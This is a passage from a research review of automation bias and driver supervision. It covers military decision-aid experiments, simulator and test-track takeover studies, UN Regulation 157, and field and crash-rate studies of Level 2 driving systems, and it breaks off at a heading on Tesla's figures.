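They also criticise the measure of situation awareness, for which operators judged how important various plant readings were. A trained operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. With eight crews in each counterbalanced condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference in failure performance, and it did not measure routine performance for comparison. The operators' own ratings of out-of-the-loop problems did change in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts.

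The first objection is convincing. The nuclear experiment shows that trained crews can work with a lot of automation and still handle a fault in the plant, but it gives little evidence of whether they would catch an error by the automation itself. The objection doesn't establish the lumberjack effect in experts, however, because only three of the 18 pooled experiments used them. Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still unclear whether the effect applies to complex workplaces. The student experiments may be the better guide for drivers, because a driver usually has no crew and no licence to supervise automation.

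### Military decision aids

Many military systems recommend an action and leave a person to approve it. The usual worry is that the person will rely too much on the recommendation, which is called automation bias. The operator may accept bad advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the system gave no alert (an error of omission). Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, argued in 2004 that time pressure can make the bias worse, because people who already have a computer's answer tend not to look for evidence against it.

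*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared manual targeting with partial and full automation. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target, but the pilot controlled weapon release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation, and the paper recommends leaving weapon release to the pilot. This result does not show whether a pilot would refuse to fire at a target that the computer had wrongly identified.

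Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested a similar judgement on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants used a few identifying features to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to classify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then gave an opinion, and the participant could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomised whether the opinion was correct, so it was wrong about half the time.

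Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from the algorithm, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for people who knew somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

This measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it shows how much people relied on the advice but not whether they relied on it too much. Participants also identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly on average, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing, so they had good reason to listen to advice.

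*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the results of giving the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. It compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The comparison uses only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

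The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all rounds, including those in which the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, a difference that accounts for practice scores and background in AI. The cadets also changed their answer more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when they described it as still being tested (4.6%). That is a sensible habit, although in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

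Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure is probably inflated. They say the analysis covers advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but they count 1,592 rounds for the public. That is about the number of easier rounds in which the public received any AI advice, since 702 people had five easier rounds each and received AI advice in about four-ninths of them. If the count includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant, many of the supposed rejections came from people who were already right and had nothing to change.

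It is also unclear whether training explains the cadets' advantage. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Kahn and colleagues offer some evidence against this, but they compared two existing groups and did not train anybody. The cadets were already better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against 52% for the public, and they took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

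The test also covers only errors of commission. The operator of a Patriot system in automatic mode has to stop a wrong engagement without being prompted to reconsider it, which is a different and probably harder task. The participants were cadets, so the results may not apply to experienced operators.

### Which way the laboratory errs

Errors in these experiments come minutes apart, whereas a driver may go years without seeing a dangerous one. Even the better of the constant routines used by Parasuraman and colleagues missed one malfunction in eight. People who have recently seen a machine fail are likely to watch it more closely, so the rescue probability measured in the laboratory is probably too high. Researchers could count only the first machine failure each participant encounters, but they would then get one result per person and would need nearly 400 people to measure a rescue probability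 of 50% to within five percentage points.

The experiments also don't show how the rescue probability changes as errors become very rare. Kahn and colleagues cite a finding that people make more mistakes with automation that is always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. They infer that higher accuracy increases automation bias. But the two kinds of automation differ in consistency as well as accuracy, and Parasuraman's results suggest that consistency matters.

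Short experiments probably also make supervisors look better than they would be in practice. A session of a few hours leaves out the months in which manual skills fade and trust in the machine grows.

Using students could bias the results either way. Students lack the knowledge to diagnose faults in a complicated system, so licensed operators would probably recover better. But students may also be less complacent, because they haven't worked through many shifts on which nothing went wrong. Using students matters less in studies of cars, because most drivers have no special training either.

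Participants may try less hard than they would in real danger, because nobody gets hurt when they miss a failure. Experiments would then understate the rescue probability. This effect may be small for drivers, who rarely feel in danger on a quiet motorway. However, participants may watch more carefully than they would at work, because they know that somebody is observing them and often suspect that the experimenter has arranged for something to go wrong.

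Harmful interventions are especially hard to study in the laboratory because mistakes there have no real consequences. In the aircraft test, someone who wrongly rejects a warning does not let a missile through. Researchers cannot determine from these experiments whether a real operator would veto less often for fear of the missile, or more often for fear of fratricide, the killing of their own side's forces.

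Laboratory displays may also make errors harder to notice than on the road. A driver can see the lane markings and feel the car drift, while a participant may have only a gauge to check. The laboratory detection rates could therefore underestimate how often people notice an obvious hazard straight ahead, though they probably overestimate how often people notice a subtle error after years of trouble-free use.

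## Simulator and test-track experiments on taking back control

Most experiments on automated driving test how people respond to a takeover request. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) point out in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* that researchers know much less about drivers who get no request and have to notice the problem unaided. This gap in the research matters most for Level 2 cars.

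### The standard takeover experiment

A participant sits in a driving simulator, switches on the automation and then does something else, such as reading or using a tablet. After several minutes, the car issues a takeover request. The driver then has a fixed time, called the time budget, before the car would hit an obstacle or reach the limit of what it can handle. Researchers measure how long the driver takes to first steer or brake deliberately. They may also record how sharply the driver brakes or swerves, and whether the driver checks the mirrors first. Recent work still follows this design. In *Highly automated driving* (2025), participants could read a text on a side screen until a visual and audio alert gave them eight seconds to take over.

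In *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues put 32 BMW employees in a simulator at 120 km/h and told them that the automation was flawless and needed no monitoring. After about 14 minutes, while they were busy with a visually demanding task, the vehicle ahead swerved and revealed an accident blocking the lane. At the same moment, either 5 or 7 seconds before the car would have reached the accident, it issued a takeover request. Other drivers encountered the same accident while driving manually and received no alert. The results cover 28 people who used the automation and 13 who drove manually.

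| | 5-second budget | 7-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| First braking input after automation | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First steering input after automation | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Average acceleration (braking and cornering), after automation | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Average acceleration, manual drivers | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers with two extra seconds started braking about one second later, which left them about one extra second for the manoeuvre. Even with 7 seconds, drivers taking over from automation braked and swerved about twice as hard as manual drivers who had only 5. Few of them looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. This did no harm in the simulator because the researchers had left the middle lane empty, but on a real motorway it could have caused a second crash.

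The groups were small, with five manual drivers in the 5-second condition, and the difference in acceleration between the two automated groups could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore supports the claim that automation made the manoeuvre rougher more strongly than the claim that 7 seconds is safer than 5.

### How long drivers take

In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to take over without time pressure in ordinary motorway traffic at a simulated 70 mph. The drivers had been either monitoring the system or reading a newspaper. Those who had been reading responded more slowly, and their response times varied more. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) gives the full range of response times as 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

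At 70 mph, a car travels about 94 metres in 3 seconds, 313 metres in 10, and 800 metres in the 25.7 seconds of the slowest takeover.

A driver who took 25.7 seconds may not have needed that long, because without an emergency a driver may finish reading a paragraph before taking over. But designers of routine handovers, such as one before a motorway exit, have to allow for how long drivers actually take. Eriksson warned that a limit of around seven seconds, borrowed from studies of emergencies, could make drivers swerve or brake harshly when nothing is wrong.

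Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants and found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 70 mph travels about 85 metres. They calculated this from 520 results, each the average for a group of drivers in one experimental condition. These group averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. Individual drivers must vary more than this, because averaging removes the differences within each group.

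Many of the studies compared two conditions directly, which allowed Zhang and colleagues to estimate what changes the average time.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget, compared with a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, compared with not holding one | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and doing nothing else (few studies) | +1.19 s |
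| Other traffic, compared with none (few studies) | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with the hands free, compared with no task | +0.29 s |
| Takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Alert with sound, compared with a visual alert only (few studies) | −1.41 s |

Handheld devices seem to delay takeovers more than fixed screens do. A driver watching a fixed screen takes about a third of a second longer to take back control, while one holding a phone or tablet has to put it down first and takes more than a second longer. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend that carmakers forbid handheld tasks wherever an urgent takeover is possible. They found no consistent effect of age.

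Apart from the effect of the alert's sound, the largest effect in the table is that drivers take longer to take back control when they have more time to do it. The average takeover time can therefore be long because handovers were comfortable, or short because they were emergencies. Carmakers who try only to reduce this average may end up hurrying drivers.

### Why the slowest drivers matter

*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) describes the 2.72-second average as the minimum time researchers generally consider necessary for a safe takeover. An average cannot be a safe minimum, because it is too short for drivers who are slower than average.

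Suppose a car at 70 mph issues a request 7 seconds, or 219 metres, before it would hit a stopped lorry. Hard braking takes 70 metres, so the driver has to start within about 4.8 seconds. Now suppose that takeover times average 3 seconds and follow a lognormal distribution, a common shape with a long tail of slow responses. If their standard deviation is 0.75 seconds, about 2% of drivers brake too late to stop. If it is 1.5 seconds, about 11% do. The average is the same in both cases, but one group has five times as many failures. (These inputs are illustrative.)

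*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, reports that real takeover times have a long tail of slow responses. Experiments provide little information about the slowest of these. Zhang and colleagues note that some participants never responded, and that researchers left this worst outcome out of the average because there was no takeover time to record. Even if researchers counted every failure, they would need about 3,000 takeovers without one to be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 drivers fail.

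Nearly all the studies also took place in simulators, without real danger or months of uneventful driving beforehand.

Takeover time also measures only when a driver starts to act. *Getting the Driver back into the Loop* notes that drivers in simple traffic can steady the car within a few seconds, but tactical decisions benefit from a longer handover. A driver may take the wheel in two seconds and hold the lane well without knowing that a motorcycle is alongside.

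### Silent failures on a test track

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested what drivers do when a real car gives no request to take back control. They recruited 106 Volvo Cars employees who did not work on driving automation. Each supervised a car for 30 minutes on a rural test track while it followed a lead vehicle at up to 70 km/h. The lead vehicle then swerved, revealing a stationary inflatable car or a filled rubbish bag in the lane.

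According to a later analysis by Pipkorn and colleagues, the object first came into view about 11 seconds ahead but then disappeared behind the lead vehicle. When that vehicle swerved, the driver was about 60 metres, or 3 seconds, from the object.

For 76 of the drivers, the car neither braked nor gave a warning. Twenty-one of them (28%) hit the object.

The researchers had told all 76 drivers to supervise continuously and intervene when necessary. Sixteen had read written instructions, and five of them (31%) crashed. The other 60 had half an hour of training, including videos, which explained that the car did not detect objects in the road, and 16 of them (27%) crashed. The difference is too small to show that the training helped.

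Requiring drivers to hold the wheel did not help either. Nine of the 30 trained drivers who had to keep their hands on it crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who could let go. Of the nine who crashed despite this rule, seven were holding the wheel in the final seconds. Pipkorn and colleagues found that the rule did not make drivers respond earlier. Some drivers without the rule hit the object before touching the wheel.

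Victor and colleagues report that drivers crashed with their eyes on the object. This is true of the five drivers with written instructions who crashed, all of whom looked ahead for all of the last five seconds. But six of the 16 trained drivers who crashed glanced away at least once in that period, compared with about three of the 44 who avoided the object. Inattention may therefore have contributed to some crashes, although it cannot explain those in which the driver watched throughout.

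The drivers' own explanations were mostly about trust. Pipkorn and colleagues report that 95% of those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. One said, "I thought that the car would brake or stop, thus I did not act." On a seven-point scale, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 on average, and the others at 3.8. They gave these ratings after the event, so those who crashed may have exaggerated their trust to explain why they did nothing.

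Still, this account fits the drivers who watched the object all the way to impact. They had noticed it but did not decide to act, because they were waiting for the car to act. By the time it was clear that the car would not brake, they could no longer avoid a crash. Camera-based attention alerts, which many cars now have, can detect a driver looking at a phone but not one who is watching the road and wrongly expects the car to act.

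Experiencing one error did not reliably prepare drivers for the next. Halfway through the drive, the car drifted into the neighbouring lane for 16 of the participants. Six did nothing, and the car steered itself back after 8 to 18 seconds. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the rubbish bag.

The remaining 30 participants had only brief instructions and no reminders to pay attention, and their car braked by itself. Only one of them steered before it braked. Eleven had looked away from the road for more than 8 seconds at a time during the drive, and one was asleep when the inflatable car appeared. But the researchers had told this group that the car was designed to drive the whole route itself, so their behaviour is weaker evidence of how drivers act when they know that the car has limits.

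Of the 76 drivers whose car did not brake, 55 avoided the object. This 72% is a rare estimate of the rescue probability for a silent failure, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. If drivers prevented a crash after 72% of the machine's dangerous errors and never intervened wrongly, a supervised car would be safer than a person driving alone only if the machine's rate of such errors were less than about 3.6 times the person's crash rate.

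Like the laboratory experiments, this one was short and its participants knew they were being observed, so it may overstate how often a car's owner would step in. But two researchers were in the car, one of them a backup safety driver, and some participants thought hitting the target would probably not be dangerous, which could have made them less likely to step in. All 76 drivers faced a sudden obstacle, whereas a slow drift out of the lane leaves more time to respond but may be harder to notice.

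The experiment also had no manual drivers who met the same obstacle, so it cannot show how many of the 21 would have crashed without automation. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026) compared the two kinds of driving in a simulator, using other hazards. Drivers using hands-off Level 2 automation began to respond later than manual drivers and had less time left before a collision. Most manual drivers responded to hazards proactively. These results support the view that supervising automation slows people's responses, but they do not measure how many extra crashes result.

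Some warnings come so late that drivers are hardly better off than with a silent failure. In the real-vehicle tests in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars that were about to leave their lane issued takeover requests only about half a second beforehand. Most drivers in takeover experiments take longer than that to touch the controls. The driver of such a car would still have to notice the problem without help, even though the carmaker could truthfully claim that the car gives a warning.

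### What a Level 3 car must do if nobody responds

UN Regulation 157 sets rules for Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. It came into force in 2021 and applies in countries such as Germany and Japan, but not in the United States. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, and an amendment that took effect in 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h.

The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand" and requires roughly this sequence:

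1. The car issues the demand as soon as it detects an unexpected problem that it cannot handle. Before a foreseeable event, such as the end of a motorway, it must ask early enough to be able to stop by itself if nobody responds.
2. The car keeps driving while it waits. It must escalate the warning within 4 seconds.
3. If the driver has not taken over, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand. It switches on its hazard lights and slows down, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared, until it stops or the driver takes control. After a severe failure, it may begin this manoeuvre at once.

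The handover is complete only after the driver has taken hold of the wheel and the car has confirmed that they are attentive, for example from their gaze. The car must also monitor the driver before issuing any demand to take over, and must issue one if the driver leaves the seat or stays unresponsive.

A car at 130 km/h that kept its speed for 10 seconds and then braked at 4 metres per second squared would travel about 520 metres before stopping. Ten seconds is too long to wait when an obstacle is 100 metres ahead, so the regulation requires the car to brake or swerve by itself when a collision is imminent.

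These rules make a slow or sleeping driver much less dangerous than in the standard experiment, where a driver who does not respond crashes. The car will probably stop in a motorway lane with its hazard lights on. Somebody may still drive into it, though later versions of the regulation allow a car to change lanes before it stops.

But the fallback works only if the car detects the problem. If it misses an obstacle, it issues no demand, and a driver who is legitimately watching a film is very unlikely to notice. The chance that the driver intervenes in time is then probably well below the 72% for the Volvo drivers, who had at least been told to watch the road. A Level 3 car must therefore make far fewer of these undetected errors than would be acceptable in a Level 2 car.

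### Level 3 cars on the road

Few Level 3 cars have reached customers. Honda leased 100 Legend saloons with a traffic-jam system in Japan from 2021 and has since stopped making the model. Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022, later offered it in California and Nevada, and raised its top speed in Germany to 95 km/h in 2025. BMW introduced a system that works at up to 60 km/h in Germany in 2024.

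Mercedes then left Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class in January 2026, reportedly because of high costs and weak demand, and BMW reportedly decided to drop its system from the revised 7 Series. These reasons are commercial and are not evidence that drivers were failing to take over.

In December 2025, China gave conditional permits to two Level 3 models, a Changan car limited to 50 km/h in Chongqing and an Arcfox limited to 80 km/h in Beijing. The permits allowed designated companies to use the cars on specified roads but did not extend to ordinary buyers.

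Nobody seems to have published a count of failed handovers in any of these cars. UN Regulation 157 requires each car to record its transition demands and minimum risk manoeuvres, so carmakers or regulators could in principle compile one. Crash reports would be a poor substitute because they leave out successful handovers and cars that stopped safely when nobody responded.

Liang and colleagues cite a set of 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, which is the closest thing to a field record. The manufacturers' average takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and the overall average was 1.14 seconds. This is much faster than in most simulator experiments, but the drivers were probably trained testers who were already watching the road. An owner who had been reading would probably take longer.

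### Earlier requests, practice and reminders

One way to improve handovers is to ask drivers to take over sooner. *It's about time!* (2022) compared requests issued 18 and 9 seconds before a collision and concluded that earlier requests help drivers respond more safely. At 70 mph, a car travels about 560 metres in 18 seconds. It can give that much notice of a motorway exit, but not of a stopped vehicle hidden behind a lorry.

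Liang and colleagues conclude that outcomes improve as the time budget grows beyond what the driver needs, but get worse when it becomes unnecessarily long. Drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. The review suggests that cars should predict how long each driver will need and then add a margin. This would suit a driver who is visibly holding a tablet, but would help less with drivers who take unusually long, because their times are the hardest to predict. Liang and colleagues describe the upper limit only as a qualitative pattern and say that adaptive budgets need further investigation.

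Practice makes people faster. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded about a second sooner the second time they took over. Because 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people in more than one condition, their averages partly reflect practised drivers. Participants in *Highly automated driving* also tried switching the automation on and off in a training session before the experiment. A customer whose car issues a takeover request once every few months gets little such practice.

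By contrast, the training in the Volvo experiments described the car's limits without making drivers rehearse an emergency. Rehearsal might work better, but some drivers experienced the drift and then hit the rubbish bag, which suggests that a lesson from one kind of error may not carry over to another.

When the trained drivers were inattentive, the car reminded them with a message, added a sound if they remained inattentive, and finally told them that it had deactivated the automation. Between 10 and 15 seconds before the obstacle, drivers who received reminders looked ahead 93% of the time, compared with 76% for those who did not, but more than a quarter of the reminded drivers still crashed. Victor and colleagues concluded that carmakers should either build automation that does not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver has to remain in charge.

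## How drivers behave on real roads, and what crash rates show

On real roads, people use automation for months on their own trips, nearly all of which go without a problem. Researchers have studied these drivers by filming them in their cars, asking them questions and counting crashes. They can see on video that a driver looked away, but they rarely capture a crash. Crash records cover millions of drivers, but seldom include whether the automation was on.

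### Two MIT studies of Autopilot drivers

In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, Fridman and colleagues (2019) examined video of 18,928 occasions on which Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, was switched off. They found 8,729 "tricky situations" in these, which could in theory have led to a crash. Several people reviewed each situation until they agreed on whether the driver had responded in time, and they judged that the driver had done so in every case.

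According to Rei's *MIT Study*, a summary on the discussion site Slashdot, drivers anticipated the problem in 90.6% of the situations and reacted promptly in 4.5%, with the rest classed as "other". Taking over early is useful supervision, but only about 390 situations tested whether drivers could react to trouble that had already begun.

The sample also favours attentive drivers. Consumer Watchdog's *Tesla Autopilot Most Often Used For Highway-Speed Driving, MIT Researchers Say* reports that the car initiated only 0.5% of the disengagements. Drivers who saw a danger and took over, even late, therefore entered the sample, while drivers who missed one and came to no harm did not.

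None of the drivers crashed, but they covered only about 112,500 miles on Autopilot. At 95% confidence, that rules out only crash rates above about 27 per million miles, which would be extremely high.

The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High "Functional Vigilance" Among Autopilot Users* objects that MIT recruited owners partly through forums full of Tesla enthusiasts, who might want the car to look safe. Other participants drove MIT's own cars after MIT checked their driving records and gave them more training than a buyer gets. Fridman and colleagues themselves suggest that Autopilot's frequent shortcomings helped keep drivers alert. If so, drivers would supervise a better version less carefully.

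Morando and colleagues (2021), also at MIT, measured where drivers looked before and after they switched Autopilot off on 290 occasions, drawn from almost 500,000 miles of driving according to ScienceAlert. With Autopilot on, 22% of glances down or at the central touchscreen lasted more than two seconds, compared with 4% in manual driving, according to Ulitskaya (2021), in *Tesla Drivers More Distracted With Autopilot Engaged, Study Finds*. Drivers also checked their mirrors and side windows less then, and did not make up for the long glances away by looking at the road longer in between.

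This comparison has its own bias. Someone who has just taken the wheel is probably paying more attention than usual, which would exaggerate the contrast, although someone about to take the wheel may also be more attentive.

The two results are compatible, since a driver can read a message for three seconds on an empty motorway and still take over before a difficult junction. Fridman and colleagues measured how drivers who took over handled difficulties, most of which they saw coming, while Morando and colleagues measured how long drivers looked away from the road. Long glances away matter most when a danger appears without warning, like the stationary car revealed by a swerving vehicle in the Volvo experiment, and very few such events occur in a few hundred thousand miles of driving.

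*Visual attention and steering wheel control*, by the same team as the glance study, followed 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing motorways. Immediately after switching Autopilot on, they looked down or at the touchscreen more and drove hands-free more. Because the change was immediate, the gradual tiring seen in vigilance experiments cannot explain it. The drivers seem to have treated switching on the automation as permission to do something else.

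### Distraction over weeks of use

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, worked with MIT to record how drivers' behaviour changes as they get used to partial automation. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a study in which 29 volunteers drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's Pilot Assist system steered and controlled speed but required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

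Volvo updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers divided the volunteers into three groups. Drivers in all three ate, groomed themselves or used electronic devices more often with Pilot Assist on than when driving unassisted. Two groups were more distracted in the second half of the month than in the first. The third, which had the newest lane-centring and reminder software, changed little, but its members were distracted for more than 30% of the time they used the system.

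The third group may have behaved differently because of the new software, or because the researchers had by then started recruiting people who drove a lot on motorways. IIHS did not claim to know which. IoT World Today's *Study Finds Drivers Distracted by Automated Technology* notes that a 2020 IIHS study also suggested that drivers lose focus as they get used to such systems.

It is harder to say how much of the distraction the automation caused, because drivers choose when to switch it on. Some may switch it on in order to eat, and some of those would have eaten anyway. The increase over the month is better evidence that experience with the system changed behaviour, though drivers may also have become used to the car and its cameras.

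### Whether reminders produce attention

In *Finding windows of opportunity* (2024), Mueller, Gershon and colleagues studied 14 people who drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month and had never used partial automation before. The car inferred attention from steering torque. When it sensed too little torque, the central touchscreen showed an icon of hands on a wheel, a flashing blue light and a message telling the driver to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver did nothing, the car added warning tones, usually after about 15 seconds. Eventually it slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

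The participants covered 12,161 miles on Autopilot and received 3,858 reminders, or about one every three miles.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that ended at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a first-stage reminder | 3.5 s | 3.1 s |
| Reminders that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

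Drivers became better at answering the car's reminders but less engaged in driving. In the periods around first-stage reminders, the share of time with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the fourth. IIHS reports that drivers also looked away from the road and did other things more often in these periods. They had apparently learned how long they could ignore the car before it escalated.

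The system was also poor at identifying which drivers needed a reminder. Where the video was clear enough to tell, about half of the first-stage reminders came when the driver already had a hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough to register. Drivers usually stopped a reminder by nudging the steering wheel, sometimes with a knee, or by turning a scroll wheel on it, all of which they could do without looking at the road. The first-stage reminder was silent and appeared on the touchscreen, so a driver who answered it promptly may have been looking at the screen.

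The reminders clearly made drivers comply, but there is only weak evidence that they made drivers more attentive. Drivers had both hands off the wheel for 48% of the ten seconds before a first-stage reminder and 35% of the ten seconds after it, a modest and brief improvement. There was no group without reminders, so drivers might have been even less attentive without them. Breaking one long distraction into several short ones probably helps too, unless the gaps between them are too short for the driver to pay useful attention.

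Lockouts, the most severe penalty, may have had more effect. They fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, but 12 of the 16 involved the same driver, so this is mostly evidence about one person.

Camera-based reminders measure something closer to attention, but drivers can satisfy them with token compliance too. The NTSB found that brief glances reset Ford's timer.

### What owners say

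IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports a survey in which 53% of regular users of General Motors' Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating their vehicle as fully self-driving, as did 42% of regular Autopilot users and 12% of regular users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) reports that all three groups said they were more likely to do other things while using the system than while driving unassisted.

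With about 200 people in each group, the first two percentages have a margin of error of around seven points. The gap between Super Cruise and Autopilot may therefore be small, but both are clearly far above ProPILOT. This could be due to the systems' names and designs or to differences between their owners. Torque News notes that most Super Cruise and Autopilot owners were men and most Super Cruise owners were over 50, while ProPILOT owners were more evenly divided by sex and age.

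Drivers who say they are comfortable treating a car as self-driving also may not actually do so. The survey covered only regular users, leaving out owners who had tried the system and disliked it. Regular users are the right people to ask about risk on the road today, but their answers probably overstate how much buyers in general trust these systems.

Drivers' self-reports can understate or exaggerate their inattention. Respondents in *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* said that they monitored their car most of the time and seldom texted or slept, which fits poorly with what cameras have recorded. In the interviews for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, one Tesla driver said, "I have gone 44 miles without looking up on Autopilot", which may be partly a boast. Another said he took his eyes off the road for 15 to 20 seconds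 to answer emails, but he also used to read the *Wall Street Journal* on his phone while driving a Honda Civic. Automation may have given him more opportunities to read while driving, but it did not create the habit.

### Separating Level 2 from automatic braking

Cars with Level 2 systems usually also have automatic emergency braking, which activates only when a crash is imminent. Anyone who compares these cars with older ones that have neither feature will give Level 2 credit for preventing crashes that the emergency braking prevented.

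In *Convenience or safety system?*, Cicchino (2024) separated the two. She used police reports from 17 US states for model year 2017 to 2019 Nissan Rogues and 2013 to 2017 BMWs. Because these features were optional in some years, she could compare otherwise similar cars. She counted motorway crashes in which the car hit the one ahead or left its lane unintentionally, the kinds that Level 2 should be best at preventing.

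Nissan Rogues with emergency braking alone had 49% fewer rear-end crashes per mile on motorways than Rogues without it. Those that also had Level 2 had 62% fewer. Most of the fully equipped car's apparent benefit therefore came from emergency braking, which does not need a supervisor.

The table compares crash rates for cars with Level 2 against those for cars with only the corresponding crash-avoidance feature, which is emergency braking for rear-end crashes and lane-departure prevention for the other crash types. A rate ratio of 0.74 means the cars with Level 2 had a 26% lower crash rate. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

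| Cars and crash type | Rate ratio on motorways | Rate ratio on roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, rear-end | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Nissan, lane departure | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
| BMW, lane departure | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | No significant difference |

Cars with Nissan's system had a rate of these crashes about a quarter lower on motorways, but something else about the cars or their owners was probably responsible. The difference was at least as large on slow roads, where drivers would seldom use the system and where its lane centring works only behind another vehicle. The difference in lane departures was also greatest in the dark, so cars with Level 2 may have had better headlights.

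The slow-road check is limited because Cicchino knew each group's total mileage but not how much of it was on motorways. If people who bought Level 2 did more of their driving on motorways, they would have fewer crashes on slow roads because they drove there less, and the motorway figures would understate any benefit of the system. The check therefore casts serious doubt on the apparent benefit without disproving it.

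Insurance claims show a similar pattern. Cicchino reports that the Highway Loss Data Institute, IIHS's sister organisation, studied the same models in 2021. Rogues with emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property, and adding Level 2 produced no further reduction. BMWs with emergency braking had 13% fewer claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, had 25% fewer. Adding automated steering to make a Level 2 system produced no further reduction. The larger reduction may not be due to cruise control, because BMW fitted cars that had it with a more capable version of emergency braking.

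Cicchino notes that a comparison of General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise also found no meaningful difference in motorway crashes. In another study, hard braking was less common with Super Cruise on than in manual driving under similar conditions. That is encouraging, but hard braking is only a proxy for crashes, and a driver who fails to notice a stopped car may not brake at all.

IIHS's president compared partial automation with "power windows or heated seats" (IIHS, 2024). The comparison is reasonable advice for a buyer who wants a safer car, but these studies don't show that Level 2 has no effect on crashes, because they could easily have missed one.

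### No effect, or too little data

Cicchino knew which cars had a Level 2 system but not when drivers used it. Usage can be very low. In one field trial she cites, Volvo drivers used theirs for an average of 8% to 20% of their motorway miles, depending on the version. Drivers never used Super Cruise in 28% of the General Motors cars that had it.

Suppose BMW drivers used their system for 15% of their motorway miles and that crashes would otherwise be spread evenly over those miles. If the system halved lane-departure crashes while it was on, the total would fall by only 7.5%, giving a rate ratio of about 0.93. If it doubled them, the ratio would be 1.15. Both values lie within the confidence interval of 0.68 to 1.17, so the BMW result is compatible with the system either halving or doubling lane-departure crashes while it is on.

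Detecting a 7.5% reduction reliably would take about 2,600 crashes in each group, assuming groups of equal size, the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Rogues with Level 2 had 69 lane-departure crashes on motorways.

The same arithmetic gives another reason to doubt that the Nissan system caused the reductions in the table. If its drivers used it for 15% of their motorway miles, preventing every crash in those miles would cut the total by 15%, not by a quarter. Chance could account for the rest, or Nissan's customers may have used the system much more than Volvo's did.

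Level 2 systems could not transform road safety by preventing rear-end crashes and unintentional lane departures on interstates. These made up only 6% of police-reported crashes in the United States in 2021, and emergency braking already prevents some crashes of these types. These studies also concern early systems. Later systems may drive better, or may leave more drivers believing that they need not watch the road.

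### Tesla's figures

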